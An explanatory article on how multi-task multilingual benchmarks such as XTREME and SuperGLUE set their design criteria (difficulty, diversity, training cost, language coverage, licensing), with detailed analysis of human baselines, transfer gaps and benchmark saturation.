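# Design criteria for multi-task, multilingual benchmarks: difficulty, diversity, training cost, language coverage and licensing

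## What these benchmarks are and where their design criteria come from

A benchmark for language models is a standard test with a fixed set of questions, known answers and a fixed scoring method, so researchers can use it to compare models. A multi-task, multilingual benchmark tests a single model on several kinds of language problem in many languages, to measure how well what the model learned in one language carries over to the others. Researchers usually assemble such a benchmark from datasets that others have already published, and they need rules for deciding which tasks, datasets and languages to include. These rules are the benchmark's design criteria. For multilingual benchmarks, *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest statement of these criteria, with six principles used to design a benchmark of nine tasks and 40 languages.

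A task is a kind of problem, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A dataset is a collection of examples of a task, usually with each example labeled with the right answer. Most datasets have three parts. The model learns from the training part, its developers tune its settings on the development part, and its score comes from the test part, which should not be used before then. For the sentence task above, XTREME has 392,702 training and 2,490 development examples in English, and 5,010 test examples in every language.

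XTREME was built for models that learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning then trains the same model on labelled examples of one task. A multilingual model is pretrained on text from many languages. Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, was pretrained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. XLM-R, the strongest of the models that Hu and colleagues tested without translation, was pretrained on more than ten times as much text, taken from the web in 100 languages. Combining languages helps because they have features in common. Johnson and Ruder (2020), in *XTREME*, the blog post that announced the benchmark, give the example of English "desk" and German "Tisch", which both come from Latin "discus".

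In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, a model learns a task from labelled examples in one language and then performs it in another language, having seen zero labelled examples in that second language. Suppose a researcher wants a model to detect contradictions between Swahili sentences but has labelled examples only in English. The researcher fine-tunes a multilingual model on English pairs such as "The library is closed" and "The library is open", with the label "contradiction". Then, with no further training, the researcher tests the model on Swahili pairs such as "Duka limefungwa" (the shop is closed) and "Duka liko wazi" (the shop is open). If the model gets these pairs right, it has applied something it learned from the English labels, because the only Swahili in its training was unlabelled text.

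Hu and colleagues chose English as the only training language, although they concede that it is not generally the best starting point for every target language. Most labelled data is in English, and a researcher can fine-tune a model once in English and then test it in all the other languages. They measured the transfer gap, which is the score on the English test set minus the average score on the other languages. On the sentence problem in 2020, the gap was 16.5 points for mBERT and 10.2 for XLM-R, but those figures are now out of date. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 recent models on three newer benchmarks and judged two of the benchmarks to be nearly solved as tests of transfer.

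### GLUE and SuperGLUE

XTREME took its form from two English benchmarks. The earlier one, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), has nine tasks that each take a sentence or a pair of sentences, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, or whether two questions mean the same. The training sets ranged from 634 examples to about 393,000, and the small ones were included to favour models that could apply what they had learned on one task to another. All nine datasets existed already. The test labels for four of them were private, so competitors uploaded their answers to a website, which scored each task and ranked systems by the unweighted average. The aim was a benchmark "both diverse and difficult", but *GLUE* gives no formal list of rules.

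The list of design criteria comes from *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the successor to GLUE. Little more than a year after GLUE appeared, the best systems had passed its human baseline, an estimate of how well people do on the same test. That left almost no headroom, the distance between the best model and that baseline. SuperGLUE has eight harder tasks, two of them versions of tasks in GLUE. The team found the rest through a public call, which brought in about 30 proposals. To narrow these down, they wrote six requirements, on substance, difficulty, evaluability, public data, format and licence. They then tested a BERT model and a group of human annotators on the remaining proposals, and dropped any task that was too easy for the model or too hard for the annotators.

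### Two lists of criteria

XTREME stands for Cross-lingual TRansfer Evaluation of Multilingual Encoders. An encoder is a model that turns text into numerical representations, which a small added component can classify. Hu and colleagues objected that earlier multilingual testing mostly used translation or classification, on languages that resembled one another. They also objected that results on a single dataset can mislead. A system can solve MLDoc, a document classification dataset, by matching keywords, and the English source of XTREME's own inference data contains superficial cues that give answers away. They credited GLUE and SuperGLUE with spurring research in English, and wanted a counterpart that varied the languages as well as the tasks. The table compares their six principles with SuperGLUE's six requirements.

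| Subject | SuperGLUE (2019) | XTREME (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Content | *Task substance:* tests understanding of, and reasoning about, English text | No rule |
| Difficulty | *Task difficulty:* beyond current systems, but solvable by most college-educated English speakers; no specialist knowledge | *Task difficulty:* hard enough that scores across languages fall short of human ones |
| Scoring | *Evaluability:* an automatic metric that corresponds well to human judgement | No rule |
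| Existing data | *Public data:* public training data required, private test labels preferred | No separate rule |
| Form | *Task format:* fairly simple inputs and outputs preferred | No rule |
| Variety | No separate rule | *Task diversity:* transfer of meaning at different levels, such as words, phrases and sentences |
| Cost | No rule | *Training efficiency:* less than a day of training on a single GPU |
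| Languages | English only | *Multilinguality:* as many languages and language families as possible preferred |
| Raw text | No rule | *Sufficient monolingual data:* enough text in each language for useful pretraining |
| Rights | *Licence:* use and redistribution for research | *Accessibility:* a permissive licence with the same two rights |

XTREME's criteria keep SuperGLUE's licence rule almost unchanged but change its difficulty rule. A SuperGLUE task had to be too hard for the best existing systems. A task could qualify for XTREME even if models already came close to human performance in English, as long as they did worse when transferred to other languages. Hu and colleagues report that many of XTREME's tasks were of this kind.

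Hu and colleagues do not explain why they left out the criteria of substance, evaluability and simple format. They probably needed no rule on evaluability, because none of the nine tasks asks for free text and all can be scored with standard measures such as accuracy. Marking the nouns and verbs in a sentence hardly counts as reasoning about a text, so a strict substance rule might have excluded the word-level tasks that the diversity principle was meant to bring in. A preference for uniform, simple formats also conflicts with diversity, since labelling every word, choosing an answer in a paragraph and finding a translation among thousands of sentences all need different handling. XTREME used only published datasets, so it could leave the public-data criterion unstated.

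XTREME made diversity a principle of its own, but SuperGLUE had already widened its range from sentences to single words in context and whole paragraphs. SuperGLUE discussed this range under format, as a qualification to its preference for simplicity.

The real additions are the criteria for training cost, language coverage and raw text, which designers of an English benchmark have little reason to consider. They don't have to choose languages or ask whether enough English text exists to pretrain a model. Many other languages may not have enough text, and Hu and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles as a rough measure. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a small encoder, fine-tuned on English and tested on eight tasks, seven of them from XTREME. The encoder averages 67.8 on the 26 languages in its pretraining text, and 62.7 when the test also includes 16 languages that were not in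 that text, such as Thai, Tamil and Yoruba. A low score in a language absent from pretraining is weak evidence of how well the model transfers.

The training cost criterion is unusual because XTREME's data is not especially large. Its biggest training set, the 392,702 pairs for inference, was also the biggest in GLUE, which had no such criterion. Hu and colleagues included it because they expected researchers working on low-resource languages, those with little digital text or labelled data, to use XTREME. These researchers may have only one graphics processor (GPU), the chip used to train models.

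The wording also shows how firm each rule is. SuperGLUE uses "must" for a suitable metric and licence, but "prefer" for simple formats. XTREME uses "should" for five of its six criteria and states the sixth, multilinguality, as a preference, so it could include two tasks that each cover seven languages.

### The nine datasets

| Dataset | Task | Level tested | Languages | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
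| XNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Sentence | 15 | Translated |
| PAWS-X | Do two sentences mean the same? | Sentence | 7 | Translated |
| POS | Part of speech of each word | Word | 33 | Independently annotated |
| NER | Names of people, places and organisations | Word and phrase | 40 | Independently annotated |
| XQuAD | Find the answer in a paragraph | Phrase in a passage | 11 | Translated |
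| MLQA | Find the answer in a paragraph | Phrase in a passage | 7 | Translated |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | Find the answer in a paragraph | Phrase in a passage | 9 | Independently annotated |
| BUCC | Find the matching sentence in another language | Sentence | 5 | Sentence pairs |
| Tatoeba | Find the matching sentence in another language | Sentence | 33 | Sentence pairs |

The language counts include English. For POS, NER and Tatoeba, they cover only the languages that XTREME selected from original collections of 90, 176 and 122 languages, respectively. Only NER covers all 40 XTREME languages. Most of the languages have test data for at most POS, NER and Tatoeba, so many combinations of the 40 languages and nine tasks have no test data.

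XNLI and PAWS-X are classification tasks, in which the model assigns one label to each pair of sentences. POS and NER are structured prediction tasks, in which the model labels each word in a sentence. In the three question-answering datasets, the model marks the part of a paragraph that contains the answer. BUCC and Tatoeba are sentence retrieval tasks and, unlike the others, use no fine-tuning. The model converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and the tester picks the foreign sentence whose vector is closest in direction to that of the original sentence.

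"Translated" in the last column means that the test questions were first written in English (for MLQA, about passages found in both languages). "Independently annotated" means only that they were not, and the annotation may be automatic. An automatic procedure produced the NER labels using Wikipedia's links and a knowledge base, so Hu and colleagues could not give a human baseline for that task.

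### From fine-tuning to prompting

All of this assumes that evaluators train the model on each task. Few people now do this with large general-purpose models. Instead, they prompt the model with a written instruction and the question, sometimes adding a few solved examples, and score the answer without changing the model's parameters. The meaning of "zero-shot" has also changed. In XTREME, it means that the model can train on thousands of labelled examples in English but none in the target language. For a prompted model, it usually means that the prompt contains no solved examples in any language. *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, runs most of its tests zero-shot in this newer sense and puts ten solved examples in the prompt for two inference tasks.

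The companies that build the largest models report multilingual ability this way. According to *GPT-5*, an article in the language-industry publication MultiLingual, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, after professional translators had translated it into 13 languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on GMMLU, a multilingual version of the same exam, and on MILU, a set of exam questions in Indian languages.

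Fine-tuning is still used where models are small or the task is labelling. *ModernELECTRA* still follows XTREME's protocol. *ltzGLUE* (2026), a GLUE-style benchmark for Luxembourgish, compares fine-tuned encoders with prompted general models, and *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) both fine-tunes and prompts the same models. Older encoders sometimes outperform newer, larger models. In *Rethinking what Matters* (2025), XLM-R scored 62.0 on part-of-speech tagging in languages other than the training language, against 38.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.1 for Gemma 2 9B, two larger models from 2024. On inference, Llama scored slightly higher than XLM-R, at 56.5 against 54.6. All three models were fine-tuned in the same way, so the results compare kinds of model and don't show how a current model would do when prompted.

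Cross-lingual transfer is harder to measure when models are prompted. Under XTREME's protocol, a tester controls which labelled examples the model gets during fine-tuning. A general model may already have been trained on labelled examples of the task in dozens of languages, or on the test items themselves (contamination). Bajpai and colleagues accept that with such models there is "no clean train-test separation". They also object to the transfer gap as a measure. Across their 20 models, scores in other languages rose almost linearly with the source-language score, and the gap can widen simply because a model improves in the source language. On one benchmark, with English as the source, the gap grew from 2.7 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 6.4 for the largest, although the largest transferred better.

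Their replacement compares the languages question by question. They ask the model each question ten times in the source language and ten times in each of the others. If *s* is the share of correct answers in the source language and *t* is the average share in the other languages, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score is the slope *m* of the line *t* = *ms* fitted through all the questions. A model that did equally well in every language would have a slope of 1. The small Gemma scores 0.584 and the large one 0.772. The line only approximates the results for single questions (it typically explains more than 60% of the variation), but it removes the advantage or penalty that a model gets merely from its level in the source language.

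Of the 2020 principles, training efficiency is most clearly tied to the older practice, because testers who only prompt a model pay to run it, not to train it. Sentence retrieval is also dated, because it needs the model's internal vectors, which a company that sells access to a model may not provide. The rule about monolingual text still makes sense, but it is harder to apply when a model's makers don't publish what it was trained on. Difficulty, diversity, language coverage and licensing apply to both practices.

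Prompting also requires a choice that neither list covers, which is the language of the instruction. Etxaniz and colleagues found in 2024 that multilingual models did better with English prompts than with prompts in the language under test. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) cites this result as a complication when comparing languages. Evaluability, which XTREME could leave out, is a problem again, because when models write their answers freely, something has to decide whether each answer is right. On two of their three benchmarks, Bajpai and colleagues used a majority vote of three models. All three were among the 20 models under test, and the vote was meant to limit any bias a judge had towards its own answers. The judges were given the correct answer, which makes judging much easier. For judging that takes more than checking against a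 correct answer, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* that model judges often agree poorly with people, especially in low-resource languages.

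## Task difficulty: keeping scores below human performance

A difficulty criterion compares a model's score with a human score on the same task. Wang and colleagues required SuperGLUE tasks to be too hard for the best existing systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. Without the second requirement, a designer could meet the first with questions that nobody can answer. Hu and colleagues required only that "cross-language performance falls short of human performance", and set no minimum for the human score or the gap.

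Call the human score *h*, the model's score in English *e*, and its average score in the other languages *t*. SuperGLUE's rule needs a high *h* and a large *h* − *e*. XTREME's rule needs only *h* − *t* to be above zero, and that difference has two parts:

*h* − *t* = (*h* − *e*) + (*e* − *t*)

The gap between a model's multilingual scores and human performance has two parts. The first is the shortfall that remains in English, which comes from the task itself. The second is the transfer gap, the drop in score from English to other languages. A task can qualify for XTREME on the transfer gap alone.

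### Separating the task from the transfer

In 2020, XLM-R scored 88.7 on XNLI in English and averaged 78.6 in the other 14 languages, compared with a human score of 92.8. Its average in the other languages was therefore 14.2 points below human performance. Task difficulty accounts for 4.1 of those points, which is the shortfall in English, and the transfer gap between English and the other languages accounts for 10.1. (Hu and colleagues give the gap as 10.2, probably because they worked from unrounded scores.) The transfer gap ranged from 5.0 points for Spanish to 17.5 for Swahili. The older mBERT was 28.5 points below human performance, with 12.0 from task difficulty and 16.5 from transfer. XLM-R reduced the first part by about two thirds but the second by only about two fifths.

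The table gives the same sum for five datasets, using XLM-R's scores in each language. XNLI and PAWS-X are scored by accuracy, and the other three by F1, which gives partial credit when the words the model marks overlap with the right answer.

| Dataset | Human figure | English | Other languages | Headroom in English | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 92.8 | 88.7 | 78.6 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
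| PAWS-X | 97.5 | 94.7 | 85.0 | 2.8 | 9.7 |
| XQuAD | 91.2 | 86.5 | 75.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| MLQA | 91.2 | 83.5 | 69.6 | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | 90.1 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 18.6 | 7.2 |

Hu and colleagues report a transfer gap of 12.4 for PAWS-X, which doesn't match their own per-language scores. Part-of-speech tagging is the extreme case of a task that is hard only in languages other than English. XLM-R scored 96.1 in English, within a point of the human score of 97, but its transfer gap was 24.3. TyDiQA-GoldP seems to be the opposite, with most of its headroom in English. All these scores are from 2020, and 2026 tests by Bajpai and colleagues suggest they are out of date.

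Hu and colleagues warn that scores in the TyDiQA-GoldP row are not strictly comparable across languages, because the test sets differ from language to language. The same is true of MLQA, part-of-speech tagging and name recognition, whereas XNLI, PAWS-X and XQuAD use the same questions in every language. On TyDiQA-GoldP, XLM-R scored 77.4 in Indonesian and 71.5 in English, although all its labelled training examples were in English. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Indonesian passages may be less complex, and the transfer gap of minus 5.9 points is very weak evidence about transfer. They add that score differences may not be linearly related, so even on parallel tests a gap of ten points need not mean the same thing on two tasks.

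Averages also don't show which questions the model gets wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) examined this in *PAWS-X* for their best model, an mBERT fine-tuned on English examples and machine translations of them. Of 2,000 test pairs, the model got 1,234 right in all seven languages, 32 wrong in all seven, and 734 right in some languages and wrong in others. Most of the 32 were hard or highly ambiguous, and some had wrong labels. Some of the mixed results came from noise in the translations, such as a name that two translators wrote differently, so not all of the 734 are failures of transfer.

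### How researchers measure human performance

The figure of 92.8 comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), which measured human performance on GLUE. Nangia and Bowman hired crowd workers, gave them short instructions and had them label 20 practice examples with the answers available. Workers who got at least 65% right could continue. They set this threshold low because they couldn't stop workers from changing their answers after looking at the labels. For most tasks, they then collected five workers' answers to each of 500 random test items and took the majority vote as the human answer. The average human score over the nine tasks was 87.1. On MNLI, the English inference dataset that XNLI extends, the workers scored 92.0 on one half of the test and 92.8 on the other, which uses kinds of text absent from the training set.

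Wang and colleagues followed the same plan for SuperGLUE, with some changes. They used published estimates for four of the eight tasks and collected their own for the other four. Workers practised on up to 30 examples. To qualify, they had to complete at least five and score at or above the median of all workers. The team then sampled 100 test items per task, or used the whole test set for one small dataset, and again took the majority vote of five people. Pay averaged $23.75 an hour.

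The criterion concerns most college-educated speakers, but this method doesn't quite measure their performance, because it admits only the better half of the people who tried the task. It also has them vote in groups of five, which removes many individual mistakes. In MNLI's labelling, single annotators agreed with the final label 88.7% of the time, the same as XLM-R's English score on XNLI. With one annotator as the standard, the 4.1 points of headroom in English disappear. Even that standard slightly overstates human accuracy, since each annotator's label counted towards the final one.

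The samples are also small. A score near 93% on 500 random items has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.3 points. For a score of 84% on 100 items, the margin is about ±7 points, which could decide whether a task is included.

Ambiguous questions also lower the human score. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the human average rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose from 80.5 to 83.5. Some of the dropped items were probably hard for anyone. On others, the workers had not been told how the dataset's makers distinguish between two labels, which BERT could learn from thousands of examples. People need far fewer examples to do well. BERT scored 86 to 87 on MNLI after training on all 393,000 examples, but only 62 to 63 when Nangia and Bowman limited it to 500, while their workers scored 92 after seeing 20.

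### The datasets that SuperGLUE rejected

Wang and colleagues published the numbers for several datasets they tried but left out, so readers can see how they applied the rule.

| Dataset | Question put to the model | BERT | People | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | Do two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same? | 91.9 | 84 | Accuracy |
| Quora Insincere Questions | Is a question on the website Quora insincere? | 67.2 | 66.7 | F1 |
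| Empathetic Reactions | How much empathy and distress does a response to a news story express? | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.45 and 0.35 | Correlation |
| GAP | Which of two names does a pronoun refer to, if either? | 91.0 | 94.9 | F1 |
| Ultrafine Entity Typing | Does a given category fit a word or phrase? | 55.0 | 60.2 | F1 |
| Query Well-Formedness | Is a search query a well-formed question? | 82.3 | 88.4 | Accuracy |

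Some of these datasets were too easy for BERT. Others were too hard for the workers, and the team had trouble training people to do well on the Quora, empathy and entity typing tasks. Both faults narrow the gap between human and model scores, so the criterion needs a separate limit on the human side. A seventh dataset, Discovering Ongoing Conversations, had both faults. It asks whether one snippet of a play continues another. BERT reached 88.4 F1 on a version with equal numbers of yes and no answers, and the team found the task hard for people because the snippets gave little context and the English was old.

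The team never stated a minimum gap between model and human scores, but they considered the 6.1-point gap on Query Well-Formedness too small, and the narrowest gaps among the tasks they kept were around 10 points. They were more flexible about the human score itself, keeping a word-sense task where people reached only 80% and a reading task where people got every answer to a question right about 52% of the time.

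A task that passes this test was hard for BERT in 2019, but it may not test anything important. A conference reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues asked whether the tasks were chosen for any deeper reason than being "more difficult", and wanted the team to sort them by the abilities they reveal. SuperGLUE's rule on task substance partly addresses this concern, but XTREME has no such rule.

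### English figures for other languages

Hu and colleagues took their human scores from earlier work rather than collecting new ones. For XNLI, PAWS-X and XQuAD, they used scores from the English datasets these are based on, and they reused the XQuAD score for MLQA because the answers have the same format. The TyDiQA-GoldP score comes from that dataset's creators. For part-of-speech tagging, they took 97% as a canonical estimate from a 2011 paper by Christopher Manning and applied it to all 33 languages. They had no human score for name recognition or for the two sentence retrieval datasets, where a person would take too long to find one translation among thousands of sentences. Nobody can therefore check whether these three datasets meet the difficulty criterion.

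They acknowledge in a footnote that performance may differ across languages, but say that English is still a reasonable proxy. This has some merit. If a translation keeps the meaning of two sentences, an educated Turkish speaker should judge the Turkish pair about as well as an English speaker judges the original.

The 92.8 for XNLI was not measured on XNLI's own English questions. MNLI's test labels were private, so Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, had to collect 7,500 new English examples. They then hired translators and gave each translation the label of its English original. To check whether the labels still held, they asked two bilingual annotators to label 100 examples each in English and in French, without any practice. The annotators recovered the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. Conneau and colleagues took the small difference as evidence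 that translation had preserved the meaning, and it is fair evidence for French.

If 83% were used as the human baseline, XLM-R's French score of 82.2 would leave less than one point of headroom instead of more than ten. This comparison is rough because the sample was tiny and the annotators worked alone, but the 83% does measure people reading French, unlike the 92.8.

In *OCNLI*, Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) had five annotators relabel Chinese examples from XNLI, and the majority vote matched the official label only 67% of the time. XLM-R scored 78.2 in Chinese. It probably outscored the annotators because many of the labels no longer fit the translated sentences, and training on English labels had taught it to predict what an English annotator would have said. The same team built a new inference dataset from Chinese texts, with native speakers writing and labelling the examples.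 On that dataset, people scored about 90% and the best model of 2020 about 78%.

There are three possible estimates of human performance on inference in Chinese: 92.8 from English speakers on English text, 67 from Chinese readers on translated text, and 90 from Chinese readers on text written in Chinese. The first and third are close, which supports the footnote in XTREME for the task in general. However, the second describes the Chinese questions in XTREME, and by that estimate XNLI in Chinese had no headroom left in 2020.

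### PAWS: rejected by SuperGLUE, included in XTREME

PAWS tests whether a model can use word order to distinguish meanings, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York." SuperGLUE excluded the dataset because BERT outscored SuperGLUE's human workers by almost eight points. A year later, Hu and colleagues included the translated version, PAWS-X, and reported a human score of 97.5, compared with 84 for those workers.

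The two figures measure different things. The 84 is a test score. Wang and colleagues had new workers label the pairs and compared their answers with the official labels. The 97.5 is an agreement rate from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019). Five raters judged each pair, the majority vote became the label, and the team calculated how often individual raters agreed with the majority. For pairs made by swapping words in Wikipedia sentences, the rate was 94.7%. The team then dropped every pair on which fewer than four raters had agreed, and the rate rose to 97.5%. After that step, the rate could not have been below 80%, because at least four of the five raters agreed on every remaining pair.

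The figure doesn't cover the whole test set either. The final Wikipedia data also contains pairs that the team made by translating sentences into German and back, and combined pairs, which raters never judged directly and whose labels were derived by rule from those of other pairs. Yang and colleagues had the sentences translated into six languages, carried over the English labels, and report no human score for any of the six.

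Neither figure is a good estimate of how well people do on PAWS-X. The 97.5 is too high because it leaves out the pairs that people found doubtful. The 84 is probably too low. Wang and colleagues call their baselines "admittedly conservative" and note that the results depend on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried. They had also trained BERT on the dataset's own labels, which follow conventions that a newcomer has to guess. Whether PAWS-X meets XTREME's criterion depends on which figure is used. XLM-R averaged 85.0 in the six other languages, which is 12.5 points below the higher figure and one point above the lower.

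The transfer gap was a better argument for including PAWS-X, because calculating it requires only model scores, not a human figure. XLM-R scored 94.7 in English, 90.4 in French and 78.7 in Japanese on translations of the same pairs. For a benchmark of transfer, the English score is arguably a more useful ceiling than a borrowed human score, at least on parallel test sets and for models that do well in English. The English score has to be reported alongside the gap, because a model that did equally badly in every language would have no gap. XTREME's successor dropped PAWS-X in 2021.

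### Claims of superhuman performance

People tend to call a leading model superhuman once it passes the human baseline. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined such claims about natural language understanding (NLU) in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looking at SuperGLUE and at SQuAD, the English question-answering dataset behind XQuAD. By then the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE, and the top systems beat it on six of ten tasks, counting two diagnostic sets.

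Declerck and colleagues found that on seven of the ten tasks, people had answered only part of the test that the models took. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 of the 3,245 questions. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and another dataset's creators hadn't disclosed it. The methods of scoring people also differed. For the first version of SQuAD, the researchers took one worker's answer as the human prediction and compared it with the other workers' answers, which Declerck and colleagues think probably understates human ability. XTREME's human figure for XQuAD and MLQA comes from that dataset.

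They also found wrong labels. One BoolQ passage calls shower gel "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "yes". In an experiment at a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants judged six pairs of sentences from SuperGLUE's word-sense task, and the majority disagreed with the official answer on three. Six items are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a person can lose points on this task by reading normally, while a model may have learned the dataset's labeling patterns in training.

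Nangia and Bowman had already given the best defence of these baselines when they presented theirs as a conservative estimate that better-trained people could beat. A low estimate is the safer error when choosing tasks. The designer may reject a good dataset, as perhaps happened with PAWS, but any task that passes leaves room for models to improve. When judging models, however, a low estimate makes it too easy to claim that a model has overtaken people. An estimate that is too high can lead a designer to admit a task on which models have little left to gain, and XTREME's figure for PAWS-X carries that risk.

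Declerck and colleagues write that, without results from a fair comparison, nobody can claim that people are still ahead either. They left XTREME out of their study because its human baselines were still about eight points above the best system overall. In doing so, they took XTREME's human scores at face value, although these are less well supported than SuperGLUE's because most come from other test sets or other languages.

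They advise benchmark makers to train and pay participants properly, describe them, and publish each person's answers so that others can recalculate the baseline. Reporting is still patchy. In an audit of 101 benchmark entries for models that handle images and text, published in *HumanVQA* (2026), only 49 reported a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge in AI models, is stricter. Under it, testers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. If there is no human baseline, testers should explain why, as Hu and colleagues did for name recognition and retrieval. For a multilingual benchmark, testers would also need to report the language in which participants took the test.

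## How long a benchmark stays difficult

A measured gap between models and people goes out of date because models improve while the test stays the same. On GLUE, the gap closed within about a year. An early system whose only pretraining was on single words averaged 63.7, then GPT reached 72.8 and BERT 80.2. Wang and colleagues report that the best score had reached 88.4 by early July 2019, above the human average of 87.1.

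When the average GLUE score passed the human estimate, models still failed at much of what the benchmark's designers wanted to test. The best systems beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. On RTE, a small inference dataset, systems had improved from about 56%, little better than guessing between two labels, to 86.3%, but people still scored nearly eight points higher. GLUE also has a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that experts wrote to test particular features of language, such as double negation. The best system's answers had a correlation of 0.42 with the correct ones, compared with 0.80 for people.

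A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Models can pass the human baseline before that happens. In July 2019, the leading model on GLUE was eight points ahead of BERT, so the benchmark could still rank models, but it could no longer show how far they were from people. SuperGLUE was meant to restore the gap between models and people, but did so only briefly. Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021) noted in *XTREME-R* that models had by then closed that gap entirely on some English test suites.

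### Uneven progress on XTREME

The gap between model and human scores lasted longer on the multilingual benchmark XTREME. The top average score rose from 55.8, for the early multilingual model XLM, to 81.4 in April 2021. XLM-R, the strongest original baseline, started about 25 points below the human score, and within a year the best system was less than 12 points below it. Google Research still hosts the leaderboard, which breaks scores down by task type and lists only model scores from 2023 or earlier.

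| System | Date | All tasks | Classification | Structured prediction | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 2020 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 69.0 | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| ERNIE-M | January 2021 | 80.9 | 87.9 | 75.6 | 72.3 | 91.9 |
| VECO 2.0 | March 2023 | 85.8 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 94.9 |
| People | – | 93.3 | 95.1 | 97.0 | 87.8 | – |

ERNIE-M, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored 12.7 points more than XLM-R. The overall score is the average of the nine tasks. Scores on the two retrieval tasks rose by 30 points, which accounted for 6.7 of the 12.7. Scores on the three question answering tasks rose by 10 points, which accounted for 3.3. Structured prediction and classification accounted for the remaining 2.6.

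Retrieval scores rose so much because the earlier pretraining did little to prepare models for the task. A model that learns to predict hidden words gets good representations of words in context. But nothing in that training pushes the vector for a whole English sentence towards the vector for its Swahili translation, which is what the retrieval tasks test. A team at New York University raised XLM-R's retrieval score from 61.6 to 76.5 by first fine-tuning it on other tasks about whole sentences. Other teams pretrained models on parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), using training exercises built on the pairs. One such model, VECO, reached 92.7, compared with 47.7 for mBERT. Pretraining on parallel text resembles the retrieval test, and Ruder and colleagues found that it did not significantly improve performance on the other tasks.

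Much of the progress elsewhere came from a change in training data. Most of the top systems fine-tuned on machine translations of the English training data, so they had seen labelled examples in the target languages. XLM-R scored 68.2 after fine-tuning on English examples alone. The leaderboard therefore compares models together with the data their makers chose, and only part of the rise in scores reflects better zero-shot transfer.

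The gap between models and people also shrank less than the official averages suggest. The human score of 93.3 is the plain average of the three human figures in the table, which has none for retrieval. The models' averages do include retrieval, so a system could move towards the human score by improving on tasks that no person had taken. Over the same three categories, XLM-R averaged 21.9 points below people and ERNIE-M 14.7, so the gap shrank by a third, compared with half on the official averages. Even this comparison slightly favours people, because their 97.0 for structured prediction covers part-of-speech tagging but not name recognition.

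XTREME shows that a benchmark can go out of use before models reach its human baseline. The top score on its leaderboard rose from 84.5 in November 2021 to 85.8 in March 2023, still below that baseline, and there are no later entries. Submissions stopped at about the time researchers were turning from fine-tuning to prompting.

### How XTREME-R restored the difficulty

Ruder's team, which included several of XTREME's designers, responded in 2021 by changing the tasks. They dropped PAWS-X and BUCC, which left recent models less room for improvement and covered only seven and five languages, respectively. They kept the other seven tasks, added three, and raised the number of languages from 40 to 50.

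XCOPA, the new classification task, tests common sense about causes and effects. The model reads a sentence and chooses the more plausible cause or result from two others. Translators made XCOPA from an English dataset on which a model had recently reached 94.8%. The best result on XCOPA was only around 70%, so most of its difficulty lay in transferring from English to other languages, as with many of XTREME's original tasks.

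The other two additions are harder forms of retrieval. In BUCC and Tatoeba, a system looks for a match among sentences that are all in one language. The new tasks mix languages among the candidates, because the best answer to a real search may be in any language. LAReQA has 13,090 questions and 13,014 candidate sentences, and each question has a correct answer in each of 11 languages. The system should rank all 11 above every wrong answer, so it loses points if it ranks a wrong sentence in the question's language above a correct one in Thai. In Mewsli-X, the system is given a name as it appears in a news article and must find the matching description among a million candidates in 50 languages.

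| New task | mBERT | XLM-R Large | People | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 56.1 | 69.2 | 97.6 | Accuracy (guessing gives 50) |
| Mewsli-X | 38.6 | 45.7 | – | Ranking score out of 100 |
| LAReQA | 21.6 | 40.7 | – | Ranking score out of 100 |

The ranking score rewards a system for placing correct results near the top of its first 20. The much larger mT5, with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.9 on XCOPA, and 77.8 when Ruder and colleagues also trained it on translated examples. They lacked the resources to fine-tune it for the two retrieval tasks, so its scores on those tasks are not comparable.

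The low scores restored some room for improvement, although the human scores are a limited basis for comparison. The two retrieval tasks again have no human score, and the 97.6 for XCOPA measures agreement among annotators, as does the inflated figure for PAWS-X.

A good reason to replace solved tasks is that they add nearly the same number to every system's average, which makes the remaining differences between systems look smaller. If two of nine tasks are at their ceiling, a system that gains nine points on each of the other seven raises its average by only seven. Researchers also tend to work on tasks where scores can still rise, and in 2020 and 2021 the easy gains were in retrieval. Removing the easy tasks redirects that effort.

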